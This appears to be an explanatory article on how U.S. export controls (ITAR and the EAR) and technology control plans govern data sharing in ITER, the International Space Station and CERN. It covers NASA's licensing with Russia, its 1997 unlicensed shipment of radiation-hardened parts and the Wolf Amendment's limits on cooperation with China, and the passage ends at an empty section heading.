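# Technology control plans and export rules in ITER, the International Space Station and CERN

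## How export controls apply inside a joint project

An export control is a national law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge may go to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments use these laws mainly to keep weapons, and civil technology that helps make them, away from rivals. But in a large international science project, engineers from many states, some of them strategic rivals, have to exchange drawings, software and test results to build one machine.

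ITER, the International Space Station and CERN have all worked under both demands. A laboratory where several governments trained artificial intelligence (AI) models together would face the same difficulty. It would have to decide which staff could see its training methods (the algorithms, data preparation and settings) and its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### The three projects

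ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union (through Euratom), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The treaty they signed in 2006 created the ITER Organization, which has its own legal personality and staff. Article 20 of the treaty leaves each member's export laws in force. Members provide most of their share as in-kind contributions, meaning finished parts or services instead of money.

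The International Space Station is a crewed orbiting laboratory. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states that act as one partner through the European Space Agency. They work under a 1998 intergovernmental agreement and did not set up an international organisation. Each partner keeps control of the modules it supplied, and Article 19 of the agreement governs the exchange of technical data.

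CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an international organisation that runs particle accelerators on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. It was founded by treaty in 1954 and has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European. The United States, China and Russia are not members, but institutes from all three have built detector parts and sent physicists. CERN publishes its results, although some radiation-tolerant chips in its detectors need export licences.

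### Which regulation covers an item

Most members of these projects have their own export laws, and complying with one country's rules does not excuse anyone from another's. U.S. law matters in all three projects because it still applies to American goods and data after they leave the country. It consists mainly of two sets of regulations. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military and space items on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civil items and dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses. According to the U.S. Department of State (2025), the EAR cover any item that falls outside ITAR and outside the exclusive authority of any other agency. Those other agencies include the Department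 of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which license certain nuclear technology and equipment.

An exporter therefore starts with the munitions list. A peaceful purpose is no way off it. Under the current definitions, in Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, the intended use of an article after export, military or civilian, does not by itself affect whether ITAR applies. Nor does building the article into something else, as a rule: a munitions-list valve inside a scientific satellite is still a munitions-list valve. An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling, which it reaches after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments. (Older guides cite different section numbers for all this, because the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) rearranged the definitions.)

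The next step for EAR items is to find the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5E002, for example, the 5 marks the category that includes information security, and the E marks technology. An A in that position would mean equipment, and a D would mean software. Each entry in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and links each reason to a column in a country chart. The exporter finds the destination in that column. A mark there means that the export needs a licence unless one of the listed exceptions applies. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence unless the destination is under embargo or the recipient or use is prohibited.

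Foreign-made goods can also come under the EAR if they contain enough controlled American content. For most destinations, that means more than 25 percent of the product's value, and for a few embargoed countries, more than 10 percent. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

### When a conversation is an export

Both regulations cover knowledge as well as objects. ITAR's term for this knowledge is "technical data", which means information needed to design, make, operate, repair or modify a controlled item. Emailing it abroad is an export. Giving it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country.

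Giving technical data to a foreign person is called a release. Letting a foreign person inspect an item counts if the inspection reveals technical data, and so does speaking or writing to them about the data. Among guidance from American national laboratories, Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples, and SLAC's *Deemed Export* includes hands-on training that conveys controlled know-how. A drawing left open on a screen can thus be an export if a foreign person reads it. ITAR also requires authorisation before anyone gives a foreign person a password or decryption key that would unlock technical data.

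According to the University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign researcher in the United States may operate EAR-controlled equipment without a licence, but releasing the technology or source code behind it to that researcher may require one. ITAR is stricter because it also controls "defense services", which include helping or training a foreign person to use a munitions-list article.

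Sending or storing unclassified technical data is not an export if the data stay encrypted from end to end, to a federal standard, and nobody outside the exchange has the means to decrypt them. eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* also requires that the data not be sent to, sent from or stored in a proscribed country, though they may pass through one in transit over the internet. The recipient still needs authorisation to read the data. A joint project can therefore use servers abroad more easily than it can give more people access to the data.

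The EAR and ITAR treat nationality differently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, only the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under ITAR, a release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) rewrote many EAR definitions to bring them closer to ITAR's, but this difference remains in the 2026 texts.

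Suppose an engineer born in China gave up Chinese citizenship when she became Canadian and now works in California on a temporary visa. Showing her a drawing is an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and China under ITAR. Showing it to an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Japan is an export to Japan under the EAR, and to both India and Japan under ITAR. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, however, U.S. green-card holders are "U.S. persons" and may see data that the law closes to foreigners, whatever their citizenship.

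ITAR's definition of a foreign person includes foreign governments and international organisations, so the ITER Organization and CERN are themselves foreign persons, regardless of who works there.

### Published information and fundamental research

Neither regulation restricts information that is already public. Under the EAR, technology is "published" once anyone can obtain it and share it freely, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. A manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers also counts as published if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The EAR makes a few exceptions, including for some encryption software. ITAR has a similar exclusion for information in the "public domain", and it also excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

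The exclusion for fundamental research also covers work before publication. The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or if publication is briefly delayed for a patent. If the team agrees to withhold a result, that result loses the exclusion.

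The protection for fundamental research covers its results, but controlled technology used in the research stays controlled. A team may discuss its measurements freely with a foreign colleague but still need a licence to show him the manufacturer's confidential design for the sensor. The same distinction applies to organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to special licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security advises that a collaboration with a listed body is not subject to those requirements as long as it remains limited to fundamental research.

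The ITAR recognises fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, a limit the EAR definition does not have. CERN and ITER therefore cannot use the ITAR's research exclusion as an American university could. If they handle munitions-list data, they must wait for it to be published or rely on a licence.

### Interface data and manufacturing know-how

In-kind contributions reduce how much information members need to share. A member that delivers a finished magnet has to supply interface data, meaning the dimensions, loads, voltages and protocols a partner needs to connect its own part safely. It can keep to itself the manufacturing know-how needed to turn the design into a working magnet.

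ITAR recognises several degrees of disclosure between these two. A foreign firm may receive only a requirement specification and design the part itself. In a build-to-print arrangement, it receives drawings and builds from them without further help. The Lexaris text limits a build-to-print package to the minimum the manufacturer needs and excludes design reasoning, engineering analysis and detailed process information. The form of approval depends on the degree of disclosure. A technical assistance agreement allows an American company to disclose data or help with assembly, but the parties need a manufacturing license agreement if the company transfers production rights or manufacturing know-how to the foreign side.

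Information needed to assemble or operate a munitions-list item is technical data even if it does not reveal how to make the item, so interface data can still be controlled. Requesting permission to share only interface data, and not manufacturing information, narrows the license request and gives the licensing office less to object to.

### What a technology control plan contains

Once a licence allows some people at a site to see an item and leaves others out, the site needs a way to keep them apart. A technology control plan is a written plan that says who may see controlled items or data there, and what barriers, markings, escorts and records enforce this. Neither part 120 of ITAR nor part 734 of the EAR provides a standard form. Plans differ from site to site, but a full one covers the following:

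- The controlled items, each with its munitions-list paragraph or ECCN.
- The people who may have access, with their citizenships and permanent residences, past citizenships included if the item is under ITAR, and the licence that covers each foreign person.
- Rooms. Controlled work goes behind locks or badge readers and out of view from corridors, since inspection by eye can be a release.
- Computer access: separate storage, individual accounts, encryption, and a decision about who holds the keys. System administrators belong on the list of people if their passwords open controlled files.
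- Marking of drawings, files and hardware, so that a colleague who comes across one knows its status.
- Escorts for visitors, with a route and an agreed list of subjects for discussion.
- Training before anyone receives access, and a signed undertaking to follow the plan.
- Records of entries, transfers, briefings and screening.
- Sanctions. The employer can withdraw access or dismiss the offender, and wilful violation of either regime is a crime with a maximum of 20 years in prison.

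The closest thing to a legal minimum is an EAR provision for employers outside the United States that want to show controlled technology to employees of other nationalities. Under one option, the employer must screen each employee, obtain a non-disclosure agreement and maintain a security plan. It must keep the screening records for five years or the length of the employment, whichever is longer, and give them to American investigators on request. The employer screens for "substantive contacts" with countries in Country Group D:5, the list of states under an American arms embargo, which includes China and Russia. These contacts include regular travel to those countries and a residence, salary or business ties there. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that nationality alone does not bar access, but substantive contacts raise a presumption of risk.

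### Government monitors at rocket launches

The strictest plans govern the launch of American satellites abroad. Section 124.15 of ITAR (U.S. Department of State, 2023) applies when the launch takes place in a country that is neither a NATO member nor a major non-NATO ally, or when nationals of such a country carry it out. The exporter needs a technology transfer control plan approved by the Defense Department and a separate encryption plan approved by the National Security Agency. It must notify the Defense Department before every meeting or other interaction with a foreign party to the export, and certify within 30 days after launch that it did so. The exporter also pays for Defense Department monitors to attend technical discussions, satellite preparation and the launch.

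If the rocket fails, American engineers need fresh approval to take part in the investigation, even if they had a licence for the launch, because explaining why a rocket failed can help its owner build a better one. Congress passed the underlying law in 1998, after American satellite companies helped investigate failed Chinese launches. Sending technical data to an insurer also needs prior approval.

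Close allies accept much of the same treatment. The UK Government's *Agreement in the form of an Exchange of Notes* (2020), which had not yet entered into force when the government presented it to Parliament, sets the terms for American rockets and spacecraft at British spaceports. Both governments designate "segregated areas", where the United States decides who may enter, using photo badges that it or its licensed companies issue. Britain designates "controlled areas" and runs general access to them, while Americans monitor the hardware and control access to it around the clock. British staff need an escort or special permission near American equipment during assembly and testing. Cameras may be used to monitor the work, and customs officers may open sealed containers only under agreed procedures. Both governments approve the control plan for a launch. The United States can suspend the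 export licence if it concludes that somebody may have broken the plan.

These arrangements suit a campaign with a fixed site, a short list of participants and an end date, after which the equipment is sent back. They would be much harder to sustain in a laboratory with hundreds of permanent staff from rival states.

### One drawing, three steps

Suppose an American laboratory holds an unpublished drawing of a controlled component. A Chinese citizen without a green card reads it there. The laboratory then emails it to an international organisation in France, where a colleague from a third country opens it. Under US law, the colleague's access to the drawing is a deemed reexport.

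| Step | If the drawing is under ITAR | If the drawing is under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese citizen reads it in the United States | State Department approval for China, which the department refuses as a matter of policy | Commerce licence if the ECCN requires one for China; usually none for an EAR99 drawing |
| The laboratory emails it to the organisation in France | State Department licence or technical assistance agreement; a manufacturing license agreement if know-how or production rights go with it | Commerce licence only if the ECCN requires one for France and no exception applies |
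| The third-state colleague reads it in France | Approval that covers every country of present or past citizenship and present permanent residency, unless an exemption for regular employees applies | No further licence if export to the colleague's most recent country would need none, or if an employee provision applies; otherwise a Commerce licence |

Encrypting the email does not change who needs permission to read it, but the colleague's employment can determine the outcome of the third step. Japan belongs to a group of countries favoured under the EAR. A Japanese citizen with no other nationality who is on the organisation's permanent staff may therefore read the drawing in France once the organisation has lawfully received it. A Chinese citizen on the same staff could in principle read it too, after the screening described above, although the same person would have needed a licence to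 read it in the American laboratory. Family visits to China several times a year might trigger the presumption of risk.

Both provisions cover only permanent and regular employees, which in practice means people hired for at least a year or full-time contract staff who work for nobody else. Visiting scientists on a university's payroll, who include most of the physicists who use CERN, do not qualify. Sharing the drawing with them requires a licence unless the EAR would allow its export to their own country without one.

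## The Space Station: sharing data with Russia under United States export law

The Space Station partners invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993, and Russia accepted eleven days later. The earlier partners all had close relations with the United States, but NASA, the American space agency, now had to exchange drawings, electronics and software with an industry that had built spacecraft for the Soviet military. The station agreement required NASA to hand over what the joint work needed, but NASA first had to get a licence for anything controlled under American export law.

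### What Article 19 requires

Under Articles 7 and 8 of the 1998 space station agreement, reprinted in Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner designs and develops its own parts of the station, while NASA is responsible for overall engineering, integration and safety requirements. Partners therefore have no general need for each other's designs, but NASA has to know enough about every module to fit them together.

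Under Article 19, each partner's space agency must transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary to fulfil that agency's own responsibilities on the station (*Article 19 Exchange of Data and Goods*, published by JAXA, Japan's space agency). A Russian request for American data therefore has to relate to something NASA is responsible for, and NASA has to agree that Russia needs it. Russia cannot obtain data under this rule just because it would be useful to another Russian programme.

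Under the Intergovernmental Agreement, no partner has to transfer anything if doing so would breach its national laws or regulations. If the Commerce or State Department refuses a licence, NASA can withhold the data without violating the agreement. The way the United States joined may help to explain this clause. Ferrazzani and Farand, in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (2014), recall that the United States treated the text as an executive agreement. This avoided a ratification vote in the Senate, but American negotiators had to keep every provision within existing US law.

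The duty under Article 19 is weaker for transfers between companies, which make most of the hardware. Governments promise their best efforts to process company requests quickly, but national law governs these transfers and the rest of the article does not apply. Boeing, for example, could not use Article 19 to demand permission to send a drawing to a Russian supplier.

Agencies normally transfer data for interface, integration and safety without any of the article's restrictions. If a partner needs detailed design, manufacturing or processing data, or the related software, for those purposes, the agency that holds them must transfer them, subject to national law, but it may attach a notice that limits their use. A missing notice does not remove the need for a licence. For example, NASA would still have to check whether a table of docking loads was a controlled export before sending it to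 Moscow without a notice.

An agency can mark data or goods as protected for export control. The recipient may then use them only for its station work, and may share them only with its contractors, unless the supplying state agrees otherwise in writing. A proprietary notice protects a company's trade secrets in technical data and can restrict copying. Classified material also needs a notice. Either side can refuse to transfer it, and the supplying state may require a security agreement first.

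Each receiving state must make sure that its agency and contractors obey the notices, for example through conditions in their contracts. A state that leaves the partnership must keep protecting what it received, unless a withdrawal agreement provides otherwise. Article 19 gives the supplying state no right of inspection, so the United States depends on Russia to enforce an American notice in Russia. Under the British-American launch agreement, by contrast, Americans guard their own hardware around the clock.

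### Sorting the data for a docking mechanism

Suppose NASA supplies a docking mechanism that will connect a Russian module to the American side of the station. It might sort the data like this:

| Data or item | Treatment under Article 19 |
|---|---|
| Ring diameter, latch positions, sealing surfaces | Interface data, normally free of notices |
| Permitted approach speed and misalignment, loads during and after docking | Interface and integration data, normally free of notices |
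| Connector layout, voltages, data protocols | Interface data, normally free of notices |
| Leak limits, hazardous materials, manual release procedure | Safety data, normally free of notices |
| A finished mechanism for tests in Russia | Goods, which NASA may mark for export control |
| Stress analysis of the latches, controller source code | Detailed design data and software: NASA transfers them only if both sides consider this necessary, and may mark them |
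| Machining and heat treatment of the latches | Manufacturing data, under the same test of necessity |
| Recipe for the seal compound | The supplier's trade secret: if Russia needs it, NASA may add a proprietary notice |
| Any classified part of the command link | No transfer unless both sides agree |

With the first four rows, Russian engineers could design a module that docks safely. They could not build a copy of the mechanism.

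Limits on sharing data are hardest to maintain when hardware fails, because safety is a partner's best argument for seeing data that the maker would otherwise keep. Suppose a latch cracks during a ground test. NASA could report the failure and lower the permitted load without disclosing the cause. But Russia is responsible for the detailed safety requirements of its own module, and its engineers may want proof that the other latches will hold, which could require the stress analysis or details of the heat treatment. If sharing that data required a licence, NASA would have to apply for one. If the government refused, NASA would not be in breach of Article 19, but the Russian side could still decline to dock.

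### What NASA shipped

The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined NASA's handling of these rules after members of Congress raised concerns about safeguards. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counts nine individual licences that the Commerce Department issued to NASA for the station between April 1995 and May 1999: six for Russia, two for Italy and one for Germany.

The Russian licences covered mostly electronics: memory chips, optical couplers (which pass signals between circuits as light) and computers for jobs such as command and control or navigation. NASA amended the first licence six times to add connectors, prototypes and circuit boards. NASA also needed licences to send hardware to Italy, a US ally. These covered hatches and the berthing mechanisms that join modules.

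Commerce also gave NASA a special comprehensive licence in May 1996, so that it could export items on an agreed list without applying each time. NASA used it once, sending a power system to Japan to test the procedure and getting it back within 30 days. By 1999 the list was out of date, and NASA officials found it easier to obtain individual licences than to amend it. Commerce replied that changes had become simpler since it put the licence into its electronic database.

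Many exports needed no licence, but NASA still had to classify the items to determine this. In 1998, these exports included a foot restraint for spacewalks sent to Canada, labels for Japan, and a bar code reader and some seat-track material for Russia.

### The parts that went without a licence

The State Department had issued NASA no licences for the station. NASA should have applied for one at least once, in January 1997, when it sent Russia radiation-hardened electronic parts for the Russian sections of the station. These parts were on the munitions list. Such parts keep working under radiation that would disrupt ordinary chips, and some can also protect missiles against the effects of a nuclear explosion.

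The mistake began with the manufacturer, whose regional office did not know the parts were on the list. A supplier passed the wrong classification to NASA's contractor, which relied on it, and NASA relied on the contractor. Under its own policy, NASA should have classified the parts itself or made sure that the contractor had done so properly.

Nobody noticed for about 18 months that NASA had shipped the parts without a licence. Then an American company with a Russian affiliate applied to the State Department for a licence to export the same parts for Mir, Russia's earlier space station. Its application wrongly stated that NASA had obtained a licence for its own shipment. NASA discovered its mistake when the State Department sent it the application for comment in June 1998.

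NASA admitted the error and reminded the Russian Space Agency and the Russian company that the parts were only for the station and that nobody could transfer them without NASA's written approval. An Article 19 export notice would impose much the same conditions. The company reported where each part was and how it was using it, and NASA accepted this account in good faith.

NASA then tightened its procedures. It required a manufacturer's export office, instead of its sales office, to confirm the classification of commercial parts, and a NASA manager to take part in the decision before anything was exported. NASA also set up an Export Control Council to review exports, started a central export database and documented its staff's training.

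### What the audits found

NASA had no formal export control policy when the programme began in 1984 or at the time of the first partnership agreement in 1988. A 1991 plan for transferring data and goods contained no procedure for deciding whether an export needed a licence. After Russia joined, NASA set up working groups with the State, Commerce and Defense Departments and started to write a technology control plan for the station. Its staff and contractors worked from drafts of that plan for five years. NASA was about to finish the plan when GAO reported in November 1999, almost a year after the first station module went into orbit.

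The Commerce Department reviewed NASA's controls in June 1998 and judged them adequate overall, but found that NASA had no formal procedure for checking that goods had reached the right place and that recipients were using them as intended. NASA introduced checks on where the goods were but not on how recipients used them.

NASA's inspector general was more critical in March 1999, finding that the agency had not identified all the controlled technologies in its major programmes. It also kept no catalogue of past classifications, so centres could not easily look up each other's decisions. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran much of the station programme, the annual audits for 1997 and 1998 were yes-or-no checklists. The auditor had not examined station exports, although they made up a significant share of the centre's total. The centre and the station programme office both reported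 having too few people for classification work, which was often rushed.

GAO recommended more detailed audits. NASA did not state whether it agreed.

The reviews mostly tested procedures and records. They found one unlicensed shipment, and only because another company wanted the same parts. The records were so thin that other unlicensed shipments may have gone unnoticed. GAO did not report that Russia had diverted anything to military use, but nobody was systematically checking for diversion.

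### Separate encryption for Russia

Some technology was too sensitive to share with Russia under any licence. The station needed encryption to stop unauthorised people from sending it commands from the ground. By 1999, NASA, Europe and Japan had agreed to use a common American standard, but NASA had not yet exported anything or applied for a licence.

Under a draft agreement, the European and Japanese partners would protect the technology as strictly as the United States did. They would buy hardware from sources approved by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NASA would help them choose the hardware, develop the software and manage the keys. NASA was also consulting the National Security Agency about the export.

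NASA officials told GAO that no licence would include Russia. The two countries would use common infrastructure to carry data between the ground and the station, but each would encrypt its commands with its own system. Both preferred this arrangement. They needed to agree on how to carry the messages, but not to show each other how they protected them.

### Engineers in Houston and Moscow

GAO's review dealt mainly with shipments, but Russian engineers also came to Houston and Americans went to Moscow, and meetings in either city could transfer as much information as a shipment. Showing controlled data to a Russian engineer in either place counted as an export to Russia. If NASA had marked the data under Article 19, the engineer could use them only for the station.

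The rules were stricter where ITAR applied, because ITAR also controls assistance. It always applied to launches. Under the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2009), the State Department kept control of all technical assistance for launching the station, including work to make a payload compatible with its rocket. An American in Moscow could therefore need one department's permission to discuss a module's computer and another's to discuss making the module compatible with its rocket.

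Satellite launches give some idea of how such limits worked on site. The licences described in GAO's *Satellite Export Safeguards* set out which technical data the Americans could share and required them to restrict foreigners' physical access to American technology. Defense and State Department records still showed problems with monitoring, unauthorised transfers and other violations. For three launches where the licence did not require monitors, Defense Department monitors attended the launch but missed some technical meetings. Attending every meeting would have been harder for the station, which involved years of them.

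In 2021 the United States tightened its export controls on Russia. But the Commerce Department exempted deemed exports to Russian nationals and items for government space cooperation from the new restrictions, according to *Export Restrictions on Russia Expanded*, a trade-law newsletter from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### Buying Zarya

The United States owned Zarya, the station's first module in orbit. According to NASA, the Khrunichev centre in Moscow built it under a subcontract to Boeing, and it launched on 20 November 1998. The module weighed 42,600 pounds, or about 19 tonnes. It supplied propulsion and fuel storage and connected the American and Russian halves of the station.

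Khrunichev signed the contract with Lockheed in October 1994, and Boeing took it over in 1995, according to ILS's *Khrunichev and Boeing Extend Cooperation, Khrunichev Receives Quality Award*. Aviation Week's *Khrunichev and Lockheed* reported an agreed price of $190 million for delivery in orbit. *ISS Zarya*, a page from the space history site Astronautix, says the United States paid $220 million for the module, less than half the $450 million price of Bus-1, the Lockheed alternative that NASA rejected.

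Delivering Zarya in orbit also meant that the partners exchanged little know-how. Khrunichev had based the module on an older Soviet craft, designed as a ferry for a military space station, so the manufacturing secrets at stake were mostly Russian. Boeing and NASA had to know how to connect the module, command it and supply it with power, but not how to build it.

American technology also reached Zarya as finished products. One of the nine Commerce licences covered radiation-hardened optical couplers for Zarya and for Russia's own service module. Khrunichev's engineers needed to know what signals went in and out of a coupler, but its maker had no reason to explain how it hardened the chip.

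A customer who buys a finished module has to judge it against written requirements. GAO's *Space Station* (2000) examined whether Zarya and the service module met NASA's safety requirements, whether NASA had waived any of them, and whether Zarya's contractor owed NASA compensation. The customer may also still need the maker after delivery. Twenty years after Zarya's launch, Khrunichev was still replacing equipment on the module and negotiating with Boeing over contracts to keep it working from 2021 to 2024.

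### From State to Commerce

Most of the station left the munitions list long before the satellite reform of 2014. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), a working group of the State, Commerce and Defense Departments had recommended moving the station and some other non-military spacecraft to the Commerce list. By 1995, Commerce was issuing licences for the station.

The 1998 law that followed the failed Chinese launches put all satellites under ITAR from 1999. But the space station stayed on the Commerce list, as item 9A004.a, while the State Department kept control of launch assistance and the technical data for detailed design and manufacturing. Like Article 19, this division put the more revealing data under the stricter rules.

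Exporters could not always tell which department was responsible for a part. At one point, State and Commerce disagreed so sharply that the National Security Council, which advises the president, intervened. The dispute put more than 30 rulings on space items on hold, and in the meantime companies exported their products under different controls, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

The Bureau of Industry and Security later added a licence exception for certain goods for use on the station, because it judged the risk of diversion to be low and the benefit high. The exception does not cover the technology behind those goods.

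In 2013 Congress restored the president's power to decide which satellites belonged on the munitions list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) created a new Commerce entry, 9A515, for many satellites and their parts. One commenter suggested adding wording to clarify that the entry did not cover the space station. The bureau accepted this in principle, so the station stayed in 9A004 and parts specially designed for it stayed out of the new entry. The table compares the 2009 rules with those that apply now.

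| Item | In 2009 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The station and hardware specific to it | Commerce, 9A004 | Commerce, 9A004 |
| Detailed design and manufacturing data for the station | State | Commerce, 9E001 and 9E002 |
| Help with fitting a spacecraft to its rocket | State | State |
| Radiation-hardened chips of the most capable kind | State | Commerce, 9A515.d |

*Classification Details*, an online copy of the Commerce list, includes the entries for station technology. Their move to that list is the most useful change in the table for people working on the station, because one department now handles both the hardware and the related technology. The chips moved in June 2014, in time to keep commercial manufacturers' next products from coming under ITAR. A shipment like NASA's unlicensed one in 1997 might fall under Commerce's jurisdiction today.

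The reform also keeps a spacecraft in 9A004 under the EAR even if it contains certain parts on the ITAR munitions list, as slides by Wolf explain. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) confirmed that ITAR does not cover routine readings of a spacecraft's health and operation, so controllers in different countries can share them much more easily than design data.

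The State Department kept control over crewed spacecraft that have their own propulsion, except those in entry 9A004 of the Commerce Control List, because someone could use such a craft to target weapons from space. It also kept control over launch failure analysis. A peaceful purpose does not take an article off the munitions list, so the station is an exception the government made for one project. Another crewed spacecraft with the same technology could still fall under ITAR.

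An item moved to the Commerce list can still be withheld from Russia. The State Department (2021) adopted a policy of denying munitions-list exports to Russia after determining that Russia had used chemical weapons against its own nationals, but it kept case-by-case review for government space cooperation. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Commerce adopted the same approach for a large part of its own list, including electronics and spacecraft. Under the Federal Register's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), it refuses most applications but individually reviews those that enable government space cooperation. NASA could still apply for licences for station parts, but approval was not guaranteed.

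### Did ITAR drive partners away from American parts?

Critics argue that ITAR slowed joint projects and led foreign companies to do without American suppliers. *The Global Exploration Strategy* (2008), by Abendschein of a Washington law firm and Jorgenson of a space consultancy, makes this case in detail. It notes that the United States was alone among the major space powers in treating civil spacecraft as munitions. A satellite usually involves foreign subcontractors, insurers and launch companies, so its maker needed several approvals, and a customer in a hurry had good reason to buy elsewhere.

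The European Union announced that it would avoid American components wherever possible in a €3.4 billion purchase for Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Thales Alenia, a European manufacturer, offered a satellite platform with no ITAR parts, and other European firms developed their own thruster valves, star trackers and motors. Abendschein and Jorgenson also cite an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that ITAR cost American component makers about $600 million a year in lost business.

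Export law also caused trouble for NASA's own missions. In 2005 an experimental NASA spacecraft called DART failed in an attempt to meet another satellite without human control. NASA's investigators partly blamed poor communication with a British supplier, which they traced to "perceived restrictions" under export law. Engineers who are unsure what they may say often say nothing, even when the law would let them speak. For the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA dropped a plan to have European companies build the spacecraft's main structure and systems, partly to reduce the number of ITAR approvals.

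NASA also adopted what Abendschein and Jorgenson call a "clean interface" approach, with standard connections that reduce the need for technical discussion between partners. They thought it had worked less well than the closer cooperation of earlier missions. If they are right, engineers who share only interface data, and so cannot see inside each other's equipment, may miss a problem that neither side would cause alone.

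There is good evidence that companies avoided American parts, because they advertised it. The evidence on how much ITAR contributed to this is weaker. European governments also had industrial reasons to favour their own suppliers, and Abendschein and Jorgenson usually write that ITAR was responsible "at least in part". They also give examples of successful trade, such as the American Atlas V rocket with its Russian engine. Most of their evidence concerns satellites and robotic missions, which were under ITAR at the time, while the station was under the EAR. Their main complaint about the station was that some sensitive technology still needed ITAR approval, which led some people to question whether the partners could operate the station safely.

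Defenders of the station's arrangements can point out that the partners built it and have kept it running. Ferrazzani and Farand, both of the European Space Agency, wrote that the partners had made their decisions "without a trace of dispute" and that space agencies had reused the clauses on data exchange in other agreements since 1988. As participants in the project, they had some reason to be proud of it, and they were praising the agreement, not American export law.

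The station's completion shows that export controls did not make the project impossible, but not how much they delayed it or added to its cost. It is also weak evidence in favour of ITAR, because the American government had taken most of the station out of ITAR to make cooperation easier. NASA evidently valued this change. According to Martin's *Lunar Exploration* (2021), NASA was working with the State and Commerce Departments to extend the station's export rules to the Gateway, a planned station in orbit around the Moon, and to commercial space habitats.

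## Chinese scientists, NASA and the AMS detector

NASA could share controlled data with Russia once it had a licence, but Congress barred it from most direct cooperation with China, even on work that involved nothing controlled. China is a member of ITER but has never been a Space Station partner. Chinese institutes nevertheless helped to build the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer (AMS), a particle detector that has operated on the outside of the station since 2011.

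### What the Wolf Amendment bars

The ban is named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. It is a condition on NASA's annual budget, so Congress has to renew it each year, and has since 2011. According to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, the version for fiscal year 2026 is section 526 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026.

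The text in the Congressional Record (2026) bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds for any bilateral cooperation with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorises it. The ban covers both planning and running joint programmes. The text also forbids spending money to host official Chinese visitors at any facility that NASA owns or uses.

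NASA can lift either restriction for a particular activity if, after consulting the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), it certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology, data or other information that matters for national or economic security. It must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification, including the agenda, main participants, place and time, to the appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity.

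The House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (May 2026) describes the FBI as the certifying body. Under the statute, NASA is responsible for certifying, but it is unlikely to overrule the FBI because it depends on the same committees for its budget. NASA told the Select Committee that it had made fewer than 50 certifications since 2011, covering conferences, bilateral meetings and some joint science.

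The clause differs from an export licence in most respects:

| | Export licence | Wolf Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What makes approval necessary | The item or information, its destination, and who will use it for what | The partner, whatever the subject |
| Whom it binds | Anyone exporting a controlled item | NASA and the White House science office, and universities through NASA's grant terms |
| Published results and fundamental research | Mostly outside the rules | No exception |
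| Who approves | Commerce or State Department | NASA, after consulting the FBI |
| Test | Licensing policy for the item and country | No risk of a sensitive transfer |

An astronomer in Arizona who wants to compare two public star catalogues with a colleague in Beijing needs no export licence, because the data are already published, but she cannot use a NASA grant for the project. If a Japanese group joins as a full partner, the project is no longer bilateral and the clause may not apply.

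### Which projects count as bilateral

NASA includes the ban in its grant conditions, as Ropes & Gray's *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) explains. Universities must certify that they comply. According to Northwestern University, the ban applies even if no money changes hands. NASA also treats a paper written only by researchers at American and Chinese institutions as bilateral collaboration, even if the publication is all they worked on together.

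Some cases are harder to classify. The House Select Committee on China describes two researchers, apparently postdocs at Texas A&M University, who also listed Chinese institutions on a NASA-funded paper. They did the work in the United States, but the committee asked whether their Chinese affiliations made the work a bilateral project. Another paper had a co-author at the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, which operates under Chinese law but belongs to a joint venture with a British university.

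The clause names China and Chinese-owned companies, not Chinese citizens. The clause alone therefore does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works at an American university from NASA's work, though showing controlled technology to that person would still be a deemed export. NASA officials have sometimes missed this distinction.

### The Langley contractor

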